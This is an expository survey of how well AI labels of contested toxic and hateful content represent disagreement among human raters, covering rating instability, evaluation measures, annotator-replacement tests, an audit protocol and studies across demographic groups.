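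In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to predict individual ratings from 2,614 people across five tasks. The model was given the text plus either the rater's age, gender, race and education or an arbitrary ID number for the rater. The demographic traits improved predictions a little, and the ID number improved them much more. For raters the model had never seen, adding the traits to the text barely improved predictions.

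Most of the improvement from demographics came from raters whose combination of traits was unique in the test data. If only one rater is a Black woman over 60 with a doctorate, her demographics identify her as surely as an ID number does. The model can then learn how she rates without learning anything about other people like her.

Zhang and Çöltekin (2026), in *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations*, reached a more favorable conclusion using richer profiles that included political ideology and, for one dataset, income. Their best model scored 0.73 (1 is perfect) on individual hate speech ratings, compared with 0.61 for a model with a separate component for each rater. They argue that the earlier design needs more ratings per person than most datasets have, which is a fair criticism of the 2023 experiment.

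Zhang and Çöltekin's results don't rule out the ID explanation, though. They tested the model on new comments but mostly on the same raters, and a longer profile is more likely to identify a single rater. The advantage also depended on the software that encoded the text. With two other encoders, a model that used no information about raters scored 0.70 on hate speech, and their best model scored 0.71.

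Average differences between groups are a good reason to recruit a human reference sample from every group that matters. Group membership only weakly predicts an individual's ratings, which is a good reason to recruit many people from each group and not to guess a missing person's ratings from their age and race. The same caution applies to persona prompts.

### Reclaimed slurs and disagreement within communities

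In the earlier example of an anti-gay slur in a friendly greeting, gay raters have knowledge that others lack. In *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) tested how much members of a community agree about such uses. They studied the n-word with Black raters, the f-word with LGBTQIA+ raters and the b-word with women. Each community has partly reclaimed the word as a sign of solidarity or pride.

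The researchers gathered about 12,000 posts from X, added examples from existing datasets, and chose 100 texts for each slur, all of which an automatic classifier had scored as either highly toxic or not toxic. Six people rated the n-word texts, six the f-word texts and nine the b-word texts. The researchers recruited all the raters through professional networks such as Black in AI and Queer in AI, and gave each a $45 gift card. Seven raters also gave interviews.

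For each text, raters judged whether the slur was derogatory, whether and how the author was reclaiming it, whom it was aimed at, and in what context it appeared. They then said whether they would want a moderation model to report the text as hate speech if the author belonged to the community, and if the author did not. The table gives Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-adjusted measure of agreement, for three of these questions.

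| Question | F-word | B-word | N-word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the use derogatory? | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| Report it if the author is in the community? | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| Report it if the author is not? | 0.24 | 0.25 | −0.06 |

Agreement was low throughout, but the alpha of −0.06 may not reflect real dispute. If nearly every rater wants nearly every text reported, the agreement expected by chance is so high that even a few disagreements can push alpha below zero.

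Chance and colleagues conclude that the disagreement is a meaningful part of how communities interpret these words, not rater error. The interviews support this in part. One trans interviewee did not reclaim the f-word because it seemed to belong more to gay men. Others described how family, country and generation had shaped their reactions. These are lasting differences between people who might choose the same category on a demographic form.

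But the disagreement had other sources too. Raters found it hard to tell the types of reclamation apart, which suggests that the question was difficult. Two people gave opposite labels to a post about women wanting "a lemonade moment" because one saw a reference to Beyoncé and the other saw nonsense. Some b-word texts were about actual dogs. No one rated a text twice, so we can't tell from the scores how much of the disagreement was stable. The study shows that members of the same community don't always agree, but not how much of their disagreement comes from values.

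The two questions about reporting also test the effect of added context. Raters were generally less willing to report the n-word and f-word when they assumed the author was in the community. A rater who sees only the text has to guess who wrote it, and two raters with the same values may guess differently.

Chance and colleagues then compared Perspective API's score for attacks on identity in each text with the share of raters who wanted that text reported. The table gives the average distance between the two, on a scale from 0 to 1.

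| Supposed author | F-word | B-word | N-word | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the community | 0.31 | 0.18 | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| Outside it | 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0.22 |

Perspective gave every text containing the n-word a score of at least 0.40. These scores were close to what Black raters wanted when outsiders used the word, but far from what they wanted when other Black people used it. Perspective also made an ordinary mistake about a word's meaning. It scored a post about smoking 20 cigarettes at once, which used the British slang word for them, 0.70 higher than the share of raters who would have reported it.

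The distances are rough because a Perspective score isn't a share of raters and, with six raters, the human figure can move only in steps of 17 points. Neither problem easily explains why the n-word distance is three times as large for authors inside the community, since the scores and raters are the same in both rows. A more capable model would probably recognize the cigarettes, but it could treat the n-word as these raters wished only if it knew who was speaking. Chance and colleagues oppose having systems infer who is speaking because it would support surveillance.

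Raters with experience of a slur are better placed than others to judge it, but a handful of them can't supply a single correct label. If a platform recruits six Black raters and stores only their majority vote, it will again discard disagreement within the community it meant to hear from.

### Ratings without a settled view behind them

Perspectivism assumes that raters have views for a dataset to preserve. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that many ratings used to train chatbots don't reflect stable preferences. They draw on survey research going back to 1964, when the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people asked the same political question months apart gave nearly random answers.

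Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish several things a rating can record. A non-attitude is an answer from someone who has no opinion but has to respond. A constructed preference is formed on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind, so rewording the question can change it. A measurement artifact comes from a badly designed task or a misreading of it. A genuine preference stays much the same over time and across wordings.

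In PRISM, a dataset of people's scores for chatbot replies, they found 44 cases where someone rated the same exchange more than once and changed the score by at least 15 points out of 100. They classed 25 of these as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artifacts and one as a genuine but unsettled view. One person scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. These proportions describe only ratings that changed, and people have much less to form a view about in a greeting than in the boomer comment.

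PluriHarms, a set of harm ratings by 100 people, provides evidence closer to contested harms. It contains three pairs of requests with the same meaning but different wording. Raters scored the two versions within 15 points of each other 71% of the time and more than 30 points apart 17% of the time. One rater gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's controls and 0 to a reworded version.

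Inattention does not seem to fully explain why raters were inconsistent, so better screening may not solve the problem. Ghafouri and colleagues found that the inconsistency persisted among people who passed attention checks, and that demographics and personality did little to predict it. They also found that removing the least consistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of the requests in PluriHarms.

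The more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores 13 points higher on average, which is a reason to be careful with such filters. This may be because people without settled views tend to be lenient. But the measure may also partly favor strict raters, since someone who scores nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. If so, removing the less consistent raters could discard a sincere, more permissive view. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering improves the trained model.

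Their argument limits perspectivism but doesn't refute it. A split vote isn't enough to show that people hold different values, and a dataset that keeps every rating may keep a lot of noise. A builder should find out which ratings are stable rather than go back to majority votes, because a majority of unstable answers is unstable too. Asking raters to judge a tenth of the items again two weeks later would add roughly a tenth to the cost, or $200 to $900 for the sample of 500 comments priced earlier.

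Repeat ratings can also separate two situations that look the same in a soft label. Suppose the boomer comment scores 0.6. Six in ten raters may be sure it is toxic and four in ten sure it isn't, and then almost nobody will change their answer. Or every rater may be torn and answer "toxic" six times in ten, and then 48% of them will give a different answer the second time (2 × 0.6 × 0.4). A clearer question or more context might help torn raters decide, but it is much less likely to change the minds of raters who are sure.

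## Measuring what an AI label leaves out

A platform with a human reference sample can have its AI label the same comments and compare those labels with the human ratings. How good the AI looks depends on the measure. Suppose the raters are the earlier pool, 70% from group A and 30% from group B, and we know exactly what share of each group calls each of four comments toxic. Comment 3 is the one with the 60-point gap between the groups.

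| Comment | Group A | Group B | All raters | AI 1 | AI 2 | AI 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Crude insult | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 1 | 1 | 0.90 |
| 2. Friendly reply | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 3. Joke about group B | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.48 | 0 | 1 | 0.45 |
| 4. Political jibe | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 | 0 | 0.45 |

AI 1 and AI 2 return hard labels, either 1 (toxic) or 0 (not toxic). AI 3 estimates the share of raters who would answer "toxic". The next table shows the scores for all three.

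| Measure | AI 1 | AI 2 | AI 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy against the majority | 100% | 75% | 100% |
| Mean distance, all raters | 0.245 | 0.255 | 0.045 |
| Mean distance, group A | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.075 |
| Mean distance, group B | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence | 0.146 | 0.154 | 0.004 |
| Correlation of variances | undefined | undefined | 0.999 |

### How each measure works

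Accuracy against the majority is the percentage of comments on which the AI gives the most common human answer. (AI 3's estimates count as "toxic" above 0.5.) This measure catches misreadings of clear cases, such as labeling the friendly reply toxic. But AI 1 gets a perfect score while giving the same label to a comment that 5% of raters found toxic and one that 48% did. AI 2 loses a quarter of its score for an answer that nearly half of the raters gave.

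Accuracy is also misleading when toxicity is rare. About 8% of the Civil Comments are labeled toxic, so a model that labeled every comment harmless would be right about 92% of the time. Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025) use the F1 score instead in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* F1 combines the share of the AI's "toxic" labels that are right with the share of toxic comments the AI finds, so a model that never labels a comment toxic scores 0. They leave out comments on which annotators split evenly, because those have no majority label to match.

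Mean absolute distance compares shares. For each comment, subtract the human share from the AI's, ignore the sign, and average the results. A hard label counts as a share of 0 or 1, so for AI 1 the calculation is:

(0.05 + 0.05 + 0.48 + 0.40) / 4 = 0.245

Some models return a label with a confidence score. In *Aligning LLM Uncertainty with Human Disagreement in Subjectivity Analysis*, Lu, Ji and colleagues (2026) convert the label and score into shares, so that "not toxic" with a confidence of 0.8 becomes 20% toxic and 80% not. A model's confidence may not match the split in people's votes, as with Anthropic's feedback model, but after this conversion the distance measures how far apart they are.

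Correlation of variances measures whether the AI is least certain about the comments that divide people most. The variance of people's ratings (the share of "yes" times the share of "no") is 0.05, 0.05, 0.25 and 0.24 for the four comments. AI 3's variances are 0.09, 0.09, 0.25 and 0.25, so the two sets are almost perfectly correlated. The measure is useful to a platform that wants the AI to pass disputed comments to a person.

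The measure ignores which answer people favored. If an AI reversed every share, rating the crude insult 5% toxic and the friendly reply 95% toxic, its variances would match the human ones exactly. The correlation would be 1, although the mean distance would be 0.51. Hard labels have no variance, so the correlation can't be computed for AI 1 and AI 2. Ni and colleagues avoid the measure on sets that contain only contested items, because people are divided about all of them.

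Distance can't replace this correlation either. In an example from Ni and colleagues, the human shares for two items are 0.33 and 0.40. A model that predicts 0.40 and 0.33 is closer on average than one that predicts 0.15 and 0.40, but only the second model correctly identifies which item is more contested.

Jensen–Shannon divergence comes from information theory. Pick either the human raters or the AI by a coin toss, and draw one rating from that source. The divergence is the average amount of information, in bits, that the rating gives about which source it came from. It is 0 if the two have identical shares and 1 if they never give the same answer. For a human share p and an AI share q:

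JS = H((p + q) / 2) − (H(p) + H(q)) / 2

Here H(x) = −x log₂ x − (1 − x) log₂ (1 − x), a measure of uncertainty that is 0 when everyone agrees and 1 for an even split. On comment 4, p is 0.40 and q is 0 for AI 1. H(0.20) is 0.722, and the average of H(0.40), which is 0.971, and H(0), which is 0, is 0.486, so the divergence is 0.722 − 0.486 = 0.236.

This measure gives more weight than the plain distance to errors near 0 and 1. AI 3 is wrong by five percentage points on both the insult and the political jibe, but the error on the insult adds more than three times as much to its divergence. The extra weight is appropriate if the difference between 5% and 10% of people objecting matters more than the difference between 40% and 45%. Otherwise, the plain distance is the better choice because it is easier to explain.

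Kullback–Leibler divergence, an older, related measure, gives different results depending on whether one starts from the people or the AI. In one direction it is infinite whenever the AI gives zero probability to an answer that someone gave, as AI 1 does on every comment here. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, found that the choice of direction could change which model best matched the Civil Comments ratings. They recommend Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is the same in both directions.

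### Losses that the totals hide

AI 1 gives the same answers as a majority vote of the whole pool, so its distance of 0.245 is a loss that majority voting had already caused. AI 2's overall distance is almost the same, at 0.255, but replacing AI 1 with AI 2 brings the labels 0.20 closer to group B and moves them 0.10 further from group A. Both changes come entirely from the joke about group B. The platform has to decide what the label should record, because measurement can't settle that. AI 2 is the better model, despite its lower accuracy, if the label should record how the people targeted by a joke take it, while AI 1 is better if it should record what most readers think.

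AI 3 has by far the smallest overall distance, but its distance for group B is more than three times that. On comment 3, its estimate is 15 points too high for group A and 45 points too low for group B. Group A is larger and counts for more in the overall share, so these errors nearly cancel. Even a perfect estimate of the overall share, 0.48, would be 18 points off for A and 42 points off for B. The groups are 60 points apart, so the two errors of any single estimate must add up to at least 60 points, and only a separate estimate for each group can avoid this.

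Group averages can hide differences too. AI 2 and AI 3 have the same distance for group B, but most of AI 2's comes from the political jibe and most of AI 3's from the joke about the group itself. An auditor should check which comments produce the largest errors for each group before deciding whether an average is acceptable.

Reversals like these are a general problem. Guerdan and colleagues proved that two measures can rank a pair of models in opposite orders unless a better score on one always means a better score on the other. The builder should therefore choose the measure before seeing the results, based on how the platform will use the labels. Otherwise, the builder can easily pick the measure that favors the cheapest model.

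### What to compare the distance with

A distance of 0.245 is hard to interpret without a comparable figure for human raters. The table gives the expected distance from the pool's true shares for several ways of labeling the four comments, with raters drawn at random.

| Source of the label | Mean distance, all raters |
|---|---|
| One rater | 0.29 |
| Majority vote of three raters | 0.27 |
| AI 1, or a majority vote of everyone | 0.245 |
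| Share among 20 raters | 0.06 |
| AI 3 | 0.045 |

AI 1 does slightly better than a vote of three raters, the kind of label many datasets contain, and this counts in favor of AI labels. But the comparison is made one comment at a time, so it doesn't capture how labels vary across similar comments when separate panels rate them. An auditor who expects a filter to be trained on the labels should also compare the average label over groups of similar comments.

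AI 3 is closer to the pool's views than a panel of 20 people would usually be. This would be hard to see in a real audit, because the true shares are unknown and the reference panel has its own sampling error. With a reference panel of 20 raters, even a flawless AI would appear to be off by about 0.06 on these comments, and a second panel of 20 people would differ from the first by about 0.09. Coming as close to the reference panel as a second human panel does is a demanding test for an AI.

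### The Alternative Annotator Test

Distances don't tell a platform whether it may replace its raters. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, offer a procedure with a yes-or-no answer. At least three people rate the same 50 to 100 items, and the AI labels them too. The test then works as follows:

1. Set one rater aside.
2. For each item, find the share of the remaining raters who agree with the AI and the share who agree with the rater set aside.
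3. Give a point to whichever share is higher, or to both sides if they are equal. Averaged over all items, the points give the probability that the AI does at least as well as the rater, and the probability that the rater does at least as well as the AI.
4. Subtract an allowance from the rater's figure, because human labels cost more. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.1 for crowdworkers, 0.15 for trained raters and 0.2 for experts.
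5. Use a statistical test to check whether the AI's figure is higher than the reduced one. If a crowdworker scores 0.85, the AI has to score significantly more than 0.75.
6. Repeat this for every rater, with a correction for running several tests. The AI passes if it beats at least half of the raters.

The test improves on the common practice of reporting an accuracy figure and declaring it high enough. Raters also disagree with the majority, so for many tasks researchers should ask whether the AI disagrees with it more often than the raters do.

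For contested harm, though, the test wrongly rewards an AI for matching the majority. Suppose six of ten raters call the boomer comment toxic, and so does the AI. If the rater set aside said "not toxic", six of the other nine agree with the AI and three with the rater, so the AI wins. If the rater said "toxic", the two gave the same answer and tie, so the AI can't lose to any of the ten. Calderon and colleagues prove more generally that when the score is agreement on categories, the best possible AI always returns the majority vote and does at least as well as every rater on every item.

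AI 1 would therefore get a perfect score of 1 with a panel that mirrored the pool. An AI that answered each comment like a randomly chosen rater would preserve the pool's disagreement across many similar comments. With a large panel rating these four comments, it would score only about 0.85. The allowance would probably let it pass, but it would rank below AI 1, which erased the disagreement.

Calderon and colleagues recognize the problem. For subjective tasks, they suggest giving more weight to items that a single rater flagged, or to raters from minority groups, and they call for other methods where disagreement is part of the task. They also found a weakness in their test that affects rare categories. In one set of ratings, the majority gave the top score to 89% of the items, so a model that always gave the top score would have passed. A toxicity model that never labels anything toxic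 could pass in the same way. To correct for this, they give more weight to items whose majority label is rare.

### AltRA-Test

The Alternative Annotator Test needs the same people to rate every item, which crowdworkers rarely do. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *ALTRA-TEST*, removed this requirement in November 2026. Their version needs at least three ratings per item but no record of who gave them:

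1. Draw a random sample of items from the dataset, as many as it contains, allowing repeats.
2. For each item drawn, pick three of its human ratings at random.
3. Make a second panel by replacing one of the three ratings with the AI's label.
4. Calculate Krippendorff's alpha for all the human panels and for all the mixed panels.
5. Allow a loss of up to 10% of the human disagreement. If the human alpha is 0.40, disagreement is 0.60 and the allowance is 0.06, so the mixed alpha has to be above 0.34.
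6. Repeat this several hundred times. The AI passes if the mixed panels clear the bar in at least 95% of the repetitions.

About 100 items are often enough for the test, which seems to work well when there is a right answer. Omar and colleagues compared 45 combinations of model and prompt with the human raters on a set of photographs with known contents. Nine combinations were at least as accurate as the average person, and eight of those passed the test. None of the 36 less accurate combinations did.

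They recommend the test only where human alpha is at least 0.2, because the allowance grows with human disagreement. In their simulations, a model that answered at random began to pass once human alpha fell below 0.1. The 0.2 minimum rules out the test for some contested material, including several of the questions about reclaimed slurs.

The standard test has no upper limit, so a model that raises agreement passes. If 60% of people call a comment toxic, two random people agree about it 52% of the time, while an AI that labels it toxic agrees with a random person 60% of the time. Adding the AI to the panel raises agreement because it never gives the minority's answer. Omar and colleagues acknowledge that such a model may remove the variation a study is meant to capture. Their test is for uses that need one answer per item, and they offer two variants for other uses.

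### Testing each group and limiting agreement

The group-wise variant, which draws panels from one group at a time, addresses a problem that Omar and colleagues demonstrated by simulating two groups of raters with different views. A model that followed the larger group usually passed the standard test, but one that followed the smaller group rarely did when the larger group dominated the pool, even if it made fewer slips than the human raters.

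The next table shows the results of the standard and group-wise tests on a large set of comments that divide people the same way the four examples do.

| Panels drawn from | Human alpha | Lowest passing alpha | With AI 1 | With AI 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.41 | 0.35 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Group A | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Group B | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.39 | 0.65 |

Both models pass the standard test, but AI 1 fails clearly in group B. AI 2 passes in both groups, even though it gets a majority label wrong. Omar and colleagues found the same problem in real models, where only one of the four that passed on the DICES conversations as a whole also passed in every demographic group. But a model can pass in every group without representing the disagreement within them. AI 2 labels the political jibe harmless, though 40% of each group would object.

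The equivalence variant adds an upper limit, so the mixed panels must agree neither much less nor much more than the human ones. An upper limit is the right idea for contested harm, but this one may be too lenient to catch AI 1. In the table, AI 1 raises alpha for the whole pool by 0.04, and the 10% allowance permits a change of almost 0.06 either way. With enough comments, a model whose labels contain no disagreement would pass. Omar and colleagues advise recalibrating the allowance for this variant, but the 12.5% they use in their simulations is even looser. The allowance would have to be about 7% or less to exclude AI 1 here.

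AI 1 passes because it supplies only one of the three ratings on each panel, and the two human raters still disagree with each other. A platform that switches to AI labels replaces all three raters, which eliminates the disagreement. Both replacement tests can show that a model would be an acceptable member of a panel, but this is weak evidence that it can replace the whole panel.

The upper limit also makes the variant hard to pass. An AI exactly as error-prone as the raters passed in only 36% of simulations with 200 items and 52% with 300, so failure on a small sample is not evidence that a model distorts people's views. Omar and colleagues leave to future work a test that compares the full spread of AI and human answers. Until someone develops one, the distance between shares for each group is more informative for contested harm than a pass.

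### Items with more than one defensible rating

The measures so far assume that each rating shows what the rater thinks. But a rater may find both answers reasonable and have to choose one. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, the final version of the paper by Guerdan and colleagues, calls this rating indeterminacy. It differs from disagreement between people because a single person can find both answers about the boomer comment reasonable.

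Suppose 30% of raters think only "toxic" is a reasonable label for the comment, 30% think only "not toxic" is, and 40% think both are. If three-quarters of the raters who think both are reasonable choose "not toxic", 40% of the recorded ratings are "toxic". Suppose an AI assesses the comment in the same way, but chooses "toxic" three-quarters of the time when both labels seem reasonable. Then 60% of its ratings are "toxic". The measured distance is 0.20, although people and the AI differ only in how they break ties. People and the AI can also choose "toxic" equally often while assessing the comment differently.

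Guerdan and colleagues proved that forced choices can't show how many raters considered both answers reasonable, even when raters make no careless errors. Their remedy is for the builder to let raters select every answer they find reasonable, or to add an option such as "Both answers are reasonable" and tell raters to use it whenever it applies. In their simulations, one rating per item with the extra option identified good models about as well as three ratings without it.

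The available Civil Comments data combine "not toxic" and "hard to say" in one category, so Guerdan and colleagues had to assume what share of the raters in that category would have accepted "toxic" as a reasonable answer. Raising this assumption from 0% to 5% doubled the estimated share of toxic comments.

It also changed which model looked best. At 30%, the model that agreed most often with the majority matched people's decisions to allow or block a comment 55% of the time, while another model matched them 84% of the time. Choosing by majority agreement lost about a third of the possible consistency. At 0%, however, majority agreement selected the best model. No one knows the true figure, so the result shows that forced choices can mislead, but it doesn't estimate how badly a typical platform would choose. An auditor can avoid guessing the figure by asking raters directly.

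### A short audit protocol

The audit below is for labels meant to record people's views. If a label is meant to apply a platform's written rule, the designers' own labels are the right comparison, and the distances are useful mainly for predicting complaints.

1. **Items.** Choose about 500 comments that no one used to write or adjust the AI's instructions. Draw half at random from the platform's content and choose the other half because they are likely to be contested. Analyze the halves separately, since a model can do well on the random half simply because most comments are harmless.

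2. **Raters.** Recruit at least 20 people per comment from each group whose view matters. Offer the option "Both answers are reasonable", and have raters judge a tenth of the comments again two weeks later. Weight the groups by their real sizes when calculating the overall shares.

3. **AI labels.** Use the model, instructions and settings that the platform plans to use. Run each comment about ten times to see whether the answers vary, but score the form of label that the platform will store. A model that can estimate shares gives no benefit if the database keeps only a 0 or a 1.

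4. **Baselines.** Score the platform's current procedure in the same way, for example by drawing three of the human ratings at random and taking their majority vote. Score a second human panel too, at least on part of the sample. The current procedure shows what the switch would change, and the second panel shows how close an excellent AI could be expected to come.

5. **Measures.** Calculate the F1 score against the majority on the random half, and the mean distance on both halves, for everyone and for each group. If the AI returns shares, add the correlation of variances on the random half. Use Jensen–Shannon divergence where small errors near 0 or 1 are important. A replacement test is a useful extra check if human alpha is at least 0.2, provided it is run for each group.

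6. **Decision rule.** Set the acceptable loss before looking at the results. A platform that stores shares might require that the AI's distance for every group be no more than 0.05 above the second human panel's. In the four-comment example, AI 3 would probably meet that standard for group A and fail it for group B.

7. **Report.** Publish the wording of the question, the number of raters in each group before and after quality checks, human agreement, and the exact model and instructions. Give every measure next to its baselines, with a margin of error from repeatedly resampling both comments and raters. List the comments with the largest errors for each group, and release the separate human ratings if privacy allows, so that others can recalculate the results for groups or measures the auditor didn't consider.

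## What comparisons of AI and human labels have found

Several research teams have run parts of such an audit on datasets that kept each person's ratings. Some conclude that AI labels hardly favor any group of raters. Others find that the labels fit some groups worse than others, or that models miss much of the disagreement among people. Differences in what the studies counted as agreement and how finely they divided the raters explain most of the conflict.

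### Agreement with groups of raters

In *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics*, Brown, Atreja and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Flash, three models from 2024, for plain labels. Two of the four datasets contain ratings of toxicity, one of offensiveness, and one of how polite emails are. Each model labeled the texts under three differently worded prompts, for a total of 75,223 labels. The researchers compared each label with every individual rating of the same text and estimated what made a match more likely.

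The raters' gender, race and education made little difference to how often the models agreed with them. On a scale where 0.5 means that a model agrees equally often with two groups, the results ran from 0.46 to 0.55, and the group that the models agreed with more varied by dataset. The models agreed more with white raters on offensiveness and politeness, but less on one of the toxicity datasets. How much a text's raters disagreed with each other was by far the best predictor of whether a model and a rater agreed. Brown and colleagues conclude that researchers who label data with models needn't worry much about under-representing particular groups.

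The researchers acknowledge that disagreement among raters lowers their agreement with the model partly for arithmetic reasons. If all ten raters call a comment toxic, a model's label can match all ten. If only five do, either label can match only five. A model that always returned the majority answer would produce the same pattern, so the result doesn't show whether models treat contested comments differently from clear ones.

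The study also reduced race to white and non-white. If a model agreed unusually often with Asian raters and unusually rarely with Black raters, the two effects could cancel out. Alipour, Sen and colleagues (2024) kept these groups separate in *Robustness and Confounders in the Demographic Alignment of LLMs with Human Perceptions*. They compared labels from GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash with 219,359 ratings from five datasets of offensive or hateful language.

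Most of the differences were inconsistent across the five datasets. For example, both models' labels matched women's ratings better than men's in four datasets, but matched men's better in the fifth. The only difference that was consistent across all five was that the AI labels correlated less with the average rating from Black raters than with the average from white raters. The table gives the figures for GPT-4o mini.

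| Dataset | Share of ratings from Black raters | Correlation with Black raters | Correlation with white raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators with Attitudes | 34% | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| Measuring Hate Speech | 9% | 0.42 | 0.47 |
| NLPositionality | 7% | 0.41 | 0.66 |
| POPQUORN | 13% | 0.42 | 0.67 |
| Social Bias Inference Corpus | 4% | 0.45 | 0.59 |

Some of the gap may come from group size, since an average of one or two ratings is noisier than an average of many, and noise lowers a correlation. A second analysis avoids this problem by using single ratings and still finds a small gap. In percentage terms, a label that would match a white rater 60% of the time would match a Black rater about 57% of the time.

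The second analysis also suggests why the favored group changes from one dataset to another. Models tend to label text offensive, so they agree more often with strict raters. If a dataset happens to include strict women and lenient men, models tested on it will agree more with the women. On a measure of fit from 0 to 1, gender, ethnicity and dataset together scored only 0.015. Adding factors such as each rater's strictness and the disagreement over each text raised the score to 0.213. The gap for Black raters remained after these adjustments.

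In November 2026, Omar and colleagues applied AltRA-Test to 11 much newer models on 300 of the 350 DICES conversations, where human agreement is 0.20, the lowest level at which they recommend the test. Four models passed when the panels drew on all 123 raters: OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Terra, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and much smaller Gemma 3 12B. They tested each model with whichever of several prompting methods suited it best, which makes passing somewhat easier.

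The researchers then repeated the test within 13 groups defined by age, education, gender or race. Only Gemma, the oldest of the four models, passed in every group. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Terra failed only among the 22 Latinx raters, while GPT-5.6 Luna failed in that group and two others.

All of these failures were narrow, and bias isn't the only possible explanation. A model that takes 13 tests is more likely to fail at least one by chance. Agreement was also highest among Latinx raters, at 0.25. The test's allowance shrinks as human agreement grows, so a model needed to keep agreement above about 0.175 among Latinx raters, compared with 0.12 for the whole pool.

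That high agreement may reflect the quality of the data. Omar and colleagues used all 123 raters, including 19 whom the DICES team had dropped for careless work, and none of those 19 was Latinx. But Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Terra both passed among Black raters, who had almost the same agreement (0.24). With margins this small, I wouldn't read much into either result without a larger sample of raters.

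Passing on one dataset is also weak evidence that a model will pass on another. With the default prompt, no model passed on Measuring Hate Speech, although its raters agreed much more, at 0.53. Across all 20 datasets in the study, which include images, audio and video, models passed in 35% of model-dataset pairs with the default prompt and in 47% with each model's best prompt.

### How a small average gap can hide a large one

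Return to groups A and B, who differ by 60 percentage points over a joke about group B. Suppose that a tenth of a site's comments are jokes like this one and that the groups agree about everything else. A model that labels all the jokes harmless matches 70% of group A's ratings of them and 10% of group B's. Averaged over all the site's comments, the gap is:

0.1 × (0.70 − 0.10) = 0.06

The largest differences that Brown and colleagues found were also about six points, yet this model's labels differ from those of nine in ten members of group B on every joke about the group. Brown and colleagues' averages therefore don't rule out serious gaps on particular comments, such as the chatbot's "lynching tree" reply in DICES.

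Whether the average is good enough depends on the use. A political scientist estimating how common offensive comments are can usually accept a gap of a few points, but a platform deciding which jokes about group B to remove can't, because its errors would all affect the same people. Researchers have to sort comments by whom they are about to find such gaps, but Alipour and colleagues list the target of a comment among the factors they left out.

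### Models trained to reason

Ni and colleagues tested whether models can predict how much raters disagree. They had models either estimate the share of raters who would choose a label or predict the most likely label ten times. They tried 60 combinations of model size, prompt and reasoning method on ratings of hate speech, emotion and the helpfulness of chatbot replies.

The main comparison was between reasoning models and ordinary chat models built on the same base. The reasoning models were DeepSeek-R1, whose developers had rewarded it for solving problems with checkable answers, such as math and coding tasks, and smaller models trained to imitate R1's output. All the models date from 2024 or early 2025, so the results describe an early generation of reasoning models.

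For each dataset, the researchers selected 200 items on which at least a third of the raters disagreed with the majority. The reasoning models' estimates were closer to the human shares in only 9 of 50 matched comparisons. The table gives the average distance from the human share on these items, for prompts without worked examples.

| Ratings | Ordinary models, answering directly | Ordinary models, reasoning step by step | Reasoning models |
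|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 0.233 | 0.207 | 0.222 |
| Helpfulness | 0.272 | 0.202 | 0.240 |
| Positive emotion | 0.294 | 0.237 | 0.260 |
| Negative emotion | 0.279 | 0.217 | 0.261 |
| Ambiguous emotion | 0.223 | 0.193 | 0.246 |

These averages are less one-sided than the 18% suggests. On all five sets of ratings, the reasoning models did worse than ordinary models that reasoned step by step, but on four of the five they did better than ordinary models that answered directly. Reasoning itself seems to help, but the way R1 and the models that imitate it learned to reason may reduce the benefit.

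The researchers also read 40 cases in which DeepSeek-R1 and its ordinary counterpart gave different estimates. In 85% of them, R1's reasoning focused on the written guidelines, as if all raters would apply them the same way, while the ordinary model's answer addressed people's different backgrounds.

All of these models did worse than a program that answered "half" every time would have done. The minority was always between a third and a half of the raters, so that program would have been off by at most 0.17, which is less than any figure in the table. It would be useless on ordinary comments, and it has the advantage of an answer chosen for contested items. The models had to infer from the text that the items were contested, and often they evidently couldn't.

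Predicting the majority label is a separate skill from predicting how people split. When the models predicted the most likely label ten times, the reasoning models were better than the ordinary ones at identifying the majority answer in 62.5% of comparisons. Larger models tended to be better at predicting the majority in 87% of the settings tested, but better at matching the split on contested items in only 57%. A platform that chooses the model that best predicts the majority may therefore get one that is no better at recognizing contested comments.

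### Evidence from Bangla and German

Nearly all of these ratings are of English text. Bangla has far less labeled data. *Are LLMs Ready to Replace Bangla Annotators?* (Hasan, Hasan and Sarkar, 2026) tested 17 models on 5,000 Bangla comments from X, Facebook and YouTube. The models chose among six labels, including "violence", "harassment" and "not hateful". Several well-known models did poorly, and GPT-4o mini had an F1 score of 42% in one category. Larger models were not reliably better than small ones.

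These scores are hard to compare with the English results. Choosing among six labels is harder than answering yes or no, and the models date from early 2025 or before. The prompts also told each model to label as a particular kind of person, such as a woman, a Muslim or a politician, so the study didn't test how models label without an assigned identity. Hasan and colleagues counted it as bias when a model changed its label between opposite identities, whereas a perspectivist would expect real women and men to differ over some comments. Without the same test in English, the study also can't show how much of the difficulty comes from the language.

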